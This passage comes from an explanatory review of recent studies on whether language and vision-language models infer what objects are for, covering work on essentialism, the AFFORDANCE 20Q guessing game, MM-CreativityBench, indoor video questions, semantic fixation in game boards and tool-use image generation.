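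Changing the purpose raised the share of answers naming the new thing by about 80 percentage points, while changing the look raised it by 11. In a second experiment, the stories gave the thing's material instead of its purpose. Changing the material raised the share by 46 points, and changing the look raised it by 26. When stories included all three, the effect of purpose exceeded that of material by 74 points for artifacts and 59 for living things, but by only 7 for things such as lightning and soil. The effects were much weaker and less consistent for BLOOM.

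Zhang and colleagues concluded that language alone may be enough to pass on essentialist beliefs. They also argued that their results answer Neufeld's *Against Teleological Essentialism* (2021), which argues that people treat a creature's purpose as a clue to a hidden scientific essence such as DNA. The stories stated what the creature was made of, so its purpose could not have served as a clue to that. This reply is incomplete, because what a chicken is made of need not be what causes it to be a chicken.

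Word association is a simpler explanation, but alone it doesn't easily explain why appearance mattered so little. GPT-3 had generated the purposes itself, so it already linked each one with the thing's name, and "decompose organic matter" might lead to "worm" without any belief about essences. But the stories described appearance using the name itself, as in "looked like a chicken", which should have been at least as strong a cue.

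Musker and Pavlick (2023), in *Testing Causal Models of Word Meaning in GPT-3 and -4*, used the theory behind the mop stories, which connects an artifact's name to its form, use and history through a chain of causes. They found evidence of this causal structure in GPT-4's answers but not in GPT-3's. All these models are now several generations old, so their preferences are mainly of historical interest. The stories also state the purpose in words, so they cannot show how a model would work out a purpose it had not been told.

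### Twenty questions about a hidden object

Most tests of affordances name the object or show it, so a model can pass by recalling what such objects do. *AFFORDANCE 20Q* (Jiang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) prevents this with a guessing game. The model being tested has to find out which of eight listed affordances, such as "pierce through" and "conduct heat", belongs to a hidden object. It may ask up to 20 yes-or-no questions about the object's material, shape, size and surface. A second model, which has a list of the object's properties, answers these questions and rejects any about what the object is or does.

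The benchmark has 1,009 games, covering 454 objects and 59 affordances. The researchers left out uses that depend on a hidden mechanism, such as playing video, and objects such as microwaves, which heat food with a magnetron. They did so because no question about material or shape could lead a player to them. They also dropped affordances that depend on circumstances, such as being a gift. The remaining uses follow from an object's physical form, so a model should be able to infer them without recall.

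To see where players go wrong, the researchers measured how much each question narrowed the choice. They picked ten example objects for each affordance. After every answer, they counted how many of each affordance's examples still fitted everything learned so far, and turned the counts into shares that add up to 1. The information gain of a question is

gain = sum over the eight affordances of (new share) × log₂(new share ÷ old share).

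Suppose each of the eight affordances starts with a share of 1/8. The player asks whether the object is made of metal, and the answer is yes. If this leaves eight examples each for "pierce through" and "conduct heat" and none for the other six, the two remaining shares each rise to 1/2, and the gain is 2 × 1/2 × log₂(4) = 2 bits. If the player then asks whether the object is rigid, and all 16 examples are, the shares stay the same and the gain is 0. The measure counts any shift in the shares, including a shift towards a wrong answer.

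| Player | Games won | Average questions in games won |
|---|---|---|
| People (five players, 30% of the games) | 64.2% | 10.7 |
| Program that asks whatever narrows the choice most | 51.2% | 4.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 45.9% | 18.5 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 41.3% | 16.9 |
| GPT-5 | 35.5% | 14.5 |
| Same 20 questions in every game | 24.8% | 20.0 |
| Eight smaller open models | 14.9–27.4% | 8.6–18.6 |

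Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was the best of the 15 models, scoring about 18 points below people. Random guessing would win 12.5% of games. Google and OpenAI have since released stronger models, so the gap may have closed.

The models usually asked about material first, then shape. Their questions were fairly informative for the first five turns, but the information gained from later questions fell towards zero. They did best on affordances that depend on a single property. On average, the models identified "conduct heat" in 55.2% of the games where it was the answer, since knowing that an object is metal is nearly enough to identify it. They identified "sink in water" in only 3.8%, which is worse than guessing, so they must have been avoiding it. Whether something sinks depends on its material, whether it has a hollow space inside and whether it soaks up water. The human players also had trouble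 late in the game. Around the tenth question they often had two or three affordances left, couldn't think of a question to separate them, and guessed.

One check on whether the models recall affordances or infer them used 295 of the games. The researchers gave the models the object's name and asked them to choose from the same eight affordances. Accuracy was between 54.6% and 75.6%, far higher than when the name was hidden, so recall evidently helps a great deal. But models given the name also didn't have to plan a series of questions, so the difference overstates how bad they are at inference. Giving them the complete list of properties but no name would make a cleaner comparison.

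The researchers also asked four models to name the hidden object after games they had won, and the models named it correctly less than 10% of the time. The models had therefore rarely won by identifying the object and recalling its use, although a model might have identified a similar object, such as a knife instead of a scalpel.

In another check, the researchers changed the properties in 30 games, for instance by making a bladed tool soft, so that a different affordance became correct. The models seldom chose the originally correct one. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the models never learned that the object was a bladed tool, so its familiar use could not mislead them.

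Giving the models rules that link properties to uses raised the scores of the eight smaller models by 4 to 15 points but lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 45.9% to 40.0%. One rule was that an object can pierce if it has a thin, pointed, rigid part. Another language model wrote the rules from databases of common knowledge, and they resemble the requirements that Stark and Bowyer set for chairs. Only about two thirds of the games had a rule for the correct affordance. In those games the rules helped every model, by nearly 18 points on average. In the others they lowered scores by 25 points, because the models tended to choose affordances that came with rules. The weaker models therefore partly lacked the knowledge that connects properties with uses, but could apply it when given it.

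The test's set-up may have held some models back. Replies were limited to 512 tokens (words or parts of words), which leaves little room for models that reason at length before they answer. The checking model also ended 36.4% of GPT-5 mini's games after three unsuitable questions in a row. GPT-5 mini won 35.8% of the games it was allowed to finish, compared with 22.8% overall. The answers given to players matched human judgment 93.4% of the time, and replacing the answering model with a stronger one changed scores by at most 2.6 points. The game is played entirely in words, so it can test whether a model infers uses from described properties, but not whether it can see those properties.

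### Finding a part that will do the job

*Advancing Creative Physical Intelligence in Large Multimodal Models* (Qian, Ha and colleagues, 2026) introduced MM-CreativityBench, a set of 333 tasks in which the usual tool is missing and a model has to use pictures to find another object with the right property. For example, a metal towel hook is denting a painted wall, and the model has to find something in the bathroom to put behind it. The correct answer is the rubber pad on the end of a shower curtain rod. The model starts with a picture of the whole scene and can ask for a closer view of any object, and then of any part, before it names an object, a part and a way to use it.

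For each task, the researchers chose an object part from a database that lists parts, their properties and the uses those properties allow, then wrote a problem that the part would solve. They added other objects, some of which allow a similar use but lack the property needed to solve the problem. In the bathroom task, a towel is tempting because it is soft.

Qwen3-VL-32B, an open model from Alibaba, did best of the eight models, choosing both the right object and the right part of it in 24.0% of tasks. GPT-5.4 did so in 19.2%. The models chose the right object in 34.5% to 44.7% of tasks, but in 19% to 27% of all tasks they chose the right object and the wrong part. In one such task, hair and soap block a narrow sink overflow. A smaller Qwen model correctly chose a beard trimmer, but picked the blade for scraping instead of the plastic comb for raking.

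GPT-5.4 inspected fewer than two objects per task on average, and in 58% of its correct answers it had never inspected the part it chose. It may have judged from the opening picture or relied on the names of objects and parts, some of which, such as "non-slip end pads", give away a property. Qwen3-VL-32B always inspected the right part before giving a correct answer, but it also inspected many right parts without choosing them.

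Common improvisations were no easier for the models than rare ones and took them more steps, which suggests that the models didn't rely mainly on recalled uses. Qian and colleagues suggest that common improvisations are those for which several objects in the scene would work. Scores also fell when more of the objects allowed similar uses, but the models didn't look around any longer.

Training helped. The researchers trained models on 868 other tasks, which shared no objects with the test. They first taught the models to imitate a systematic search through the objects and their parts, then to prefer answers based on what the pictures showed over fluent answers that relied on properties the part did not have. The smallest model, Qwen3-VL-4B, rose from 15.6% to 20.4% after the first stage and to 41.7% after both, while taking about a third as many steps as before. Some of this gain may come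 from learning what kind of answer the benchmark expects, since the training tasks came from the same database. But the models had to apply what they learned to new objects, which counts as transfer.

There are two reasons to be careful with these scores. First, a program drew the pictures. The researchers wanted every relevant part to be visible, which real photographs can't guarantee, but a pad described as rubber may not look much like rubber in a drawing. Second, each task has one correct answer. Many people would think a folded towel is a sensible way to protect a wall, but the benchmark counts it as wrong because a towel may bunch up or slip. Qian and colleagues accept that other solutions may exist, but defend allowing only one as a way to compare models consistently.

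Third, GPT-5.4 sorted the wrong answers by cause, although it had solved fewer than a fifth of the tasks itself. It most often attributed them to choosing a part with the wrong shape, material or mechanics for the job. In a larger Qwen model, Qwen3-VL-8B, training cut this error from 31.2% to 18.9% and eliminated errors that would damage something or break a stated condition. But after training, most of that model's wrong answers fit none of GPT-5.4's categories, and some of these may have been workable solutions.

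### Remote controls and manuals

Questions about real rooms require both routes. *From Where Things Are to What They Are For* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) introduces 1,555 multiple-choice questions about 134 videos of indoor spaces. Three of the six kinds of question concern where things are. The other three concern function, including which devices belong together, how to operate an appliance and why something isn't working. Each question has four options, so guessing would be right 25% of the time.

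Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest average score, 73.8%, and scored 73.2%, 67.9% and 72.1% on the three kinds of functional question. For questions about operating and repairing appliances, models with web search were allowed to use it, since the answer is often in a manual rather than in the room. Searching raised GPT-5's scores by up to 8 points when it could reason at length, but made its answers about repairs worse when it reasoned only briefly.

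Some of Gemini 2.5 Pro's mistakes came from applying general knowledge to a case it didn't fit. The researchers call one type affordance overgeneralization, and give the example of assuming that any remote control in a room operates the television. Remotes do control televisions, but a particular one may belong to the air conditioner. A person looking for the right remote would check its brand or where it lies, which could reveal this.

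GPT-5 also answered questions from its own written description of the video. Its score on which devices belong together fell only from 75.3% to 67.6%, while its scores on two kinds of spatial question fell by 26 and 31 points. Once a model has put the objects and their features into words, it can answer most questions about which objects belong together. This is consistent with recall, but a model could also have reasoned from features in the descriptions, such as brand and colour.

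Models also helped to make this benchmark. Gemini 2.5 Pro extracted the information used to generate the questions, although people checked and corrected the questions. Reviewers then rechecked those that Gemini 2.5 Pro or GPT-5 had got wrong, and sometimes changed them. Questions that both had answered correctly got less scrutiny, so the final set may slightly favor those two models.

### When the familiar answer is wrong

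The clearest evidence that recall can override what a picture shows comes from tasks unrelated to tools. Alam (2026), in *Beyond Perception Errors*, gave 14 models the final positions of four simple games, such as noughts and crosses, and asked who had won or lost. Each position came with either the usual rule, where three in a row wins, or a reverse rule that some people play, where three in a row loses.

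The picture was the same under both rules, but average accuracy was 67.1% under the usual rule and 52.5% under the reverse rule, where guessing gives 50%. Alam calls this semantic fixation, meaning that a model keeps to the familiar meaning of a word after the question has given it a new one. When he replaced "winner" and "loser" with the invented words "KAP" and "POM", accuracy under the reverse rule rose to 63.1%, close to the 65.4% under the usual rule. When he added that KAP meant a favourable outcome, accuracy under the reverse rule fell back to 53.5%. The models could therefore read the boards about as well in both cases, and the word "winner" was lowering their accuracy under the reverse rule.

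Winners under the reverse rule form a rule-based category, so the models were failing to apply a rule stated in the question. Asking the models to reason step by step raised accuracy to 85.0% under the usual rule and 74.1% under the reverse rule, but did not close the gap. Training on one rule made models better at that rule and worse at the other, while training on both improved their results on games they had not seen. The most accurate of the 14 models, GPT-5.2, scored 88.0% under the usual rule and 76.4% under the reverse rule without step-by-step reasoning. The gap might be smaller or absent in later models.

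Alam also tried pictures that contradict common knowledge, such as an animal with an extra leg. When asked to count the legs, the models were right 3.6% of the time and gave the usual number 93.2% of the time. Turning the picture upside down and calling the legs "ITEMs" raised accuracy to 22.2%. Counting legs isn't a judgment about function, but the same tendency to give the usual answer would lead a model to call a ladder climbable when four rungs are missing.

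Image and video generators have a related weakness. *TAILOR* (Li, Hong and colleagues, 2026) tested them on scenes of people doing jobs with a normal tool, an unusual tool that would work, such as a coin for turning a screw, or a tool that could not work. The generators did worse with unusual tools than with normal ones, and worst with tools that could not work. Even when the prompt described the outcome, they often showed the familiar one instead. A vision-language model scored the results, and its scores agreed closely with people's.

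### The four tests applied

Vision-language models have an advantage over fixed-label classifiers in grouping objects that look different but share a function, because a question can name the function. For example, a user can ask which objects in a picture would hold a door open and get a wedge, a brick and a heavy book. The range of objects this works for depends on the training data. In *Culture Affordance Atlas*, Nwatu, Bai and colleagues point out that the image and text collections behind these models favour wealthier, Western settings. A model trained on them may recognise a gas cooker but not a clay stove that does the same job. The paper proposes organising objects by function across cultures.

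The models do worst on changes that should determine the answer. When a visible detail contradicts what usually goes with a name, they often answer according to the name. They do this less when they reason at length or when the prompt avoids the familiar term, which means that the models contain some of the information but don't use it in their answers. The most direct test would compare a picture of a working tool and a picture of the same tool with an essential part broken, but none of these benchmarks does this.

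Vision-language models are strongest at transferring to new functions, at least in ordinary cases. Someone can ask about a use that no researcher has labelled, and the model's training text will usually have included something about it. In the comparison with A4D, GPT-5.4 did as well on the affordances that A4D had not been trained on as on the others. Unusual uses are harder, as the scores on MM-CreativityBench show. Unlike the guessing game's scores, these cannot be compared with human scores, because the main results compare the models only with each other.

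Unlike a classifier, a vision-language model can say which fact it is missing, such as whether the pistol in a photograph has a working mechanism, and ask for it. The benchmarks seldom reward this. The video questions all have a correct option, every task in MM-CreativityBench has a solution, and the guessing game forces a choice after 20 questions. The guessing game does test whether a model can tell what it still needs to find out, and the models of 2025 and early 2026 did this poorly. They ran out of useful questions while several affordances were still possible, and they could also fail to notice when they had enough information. In one game, DeepSeek-V4-Flash had learned enough by its third question to settle on "pierce through" but still used all 20.
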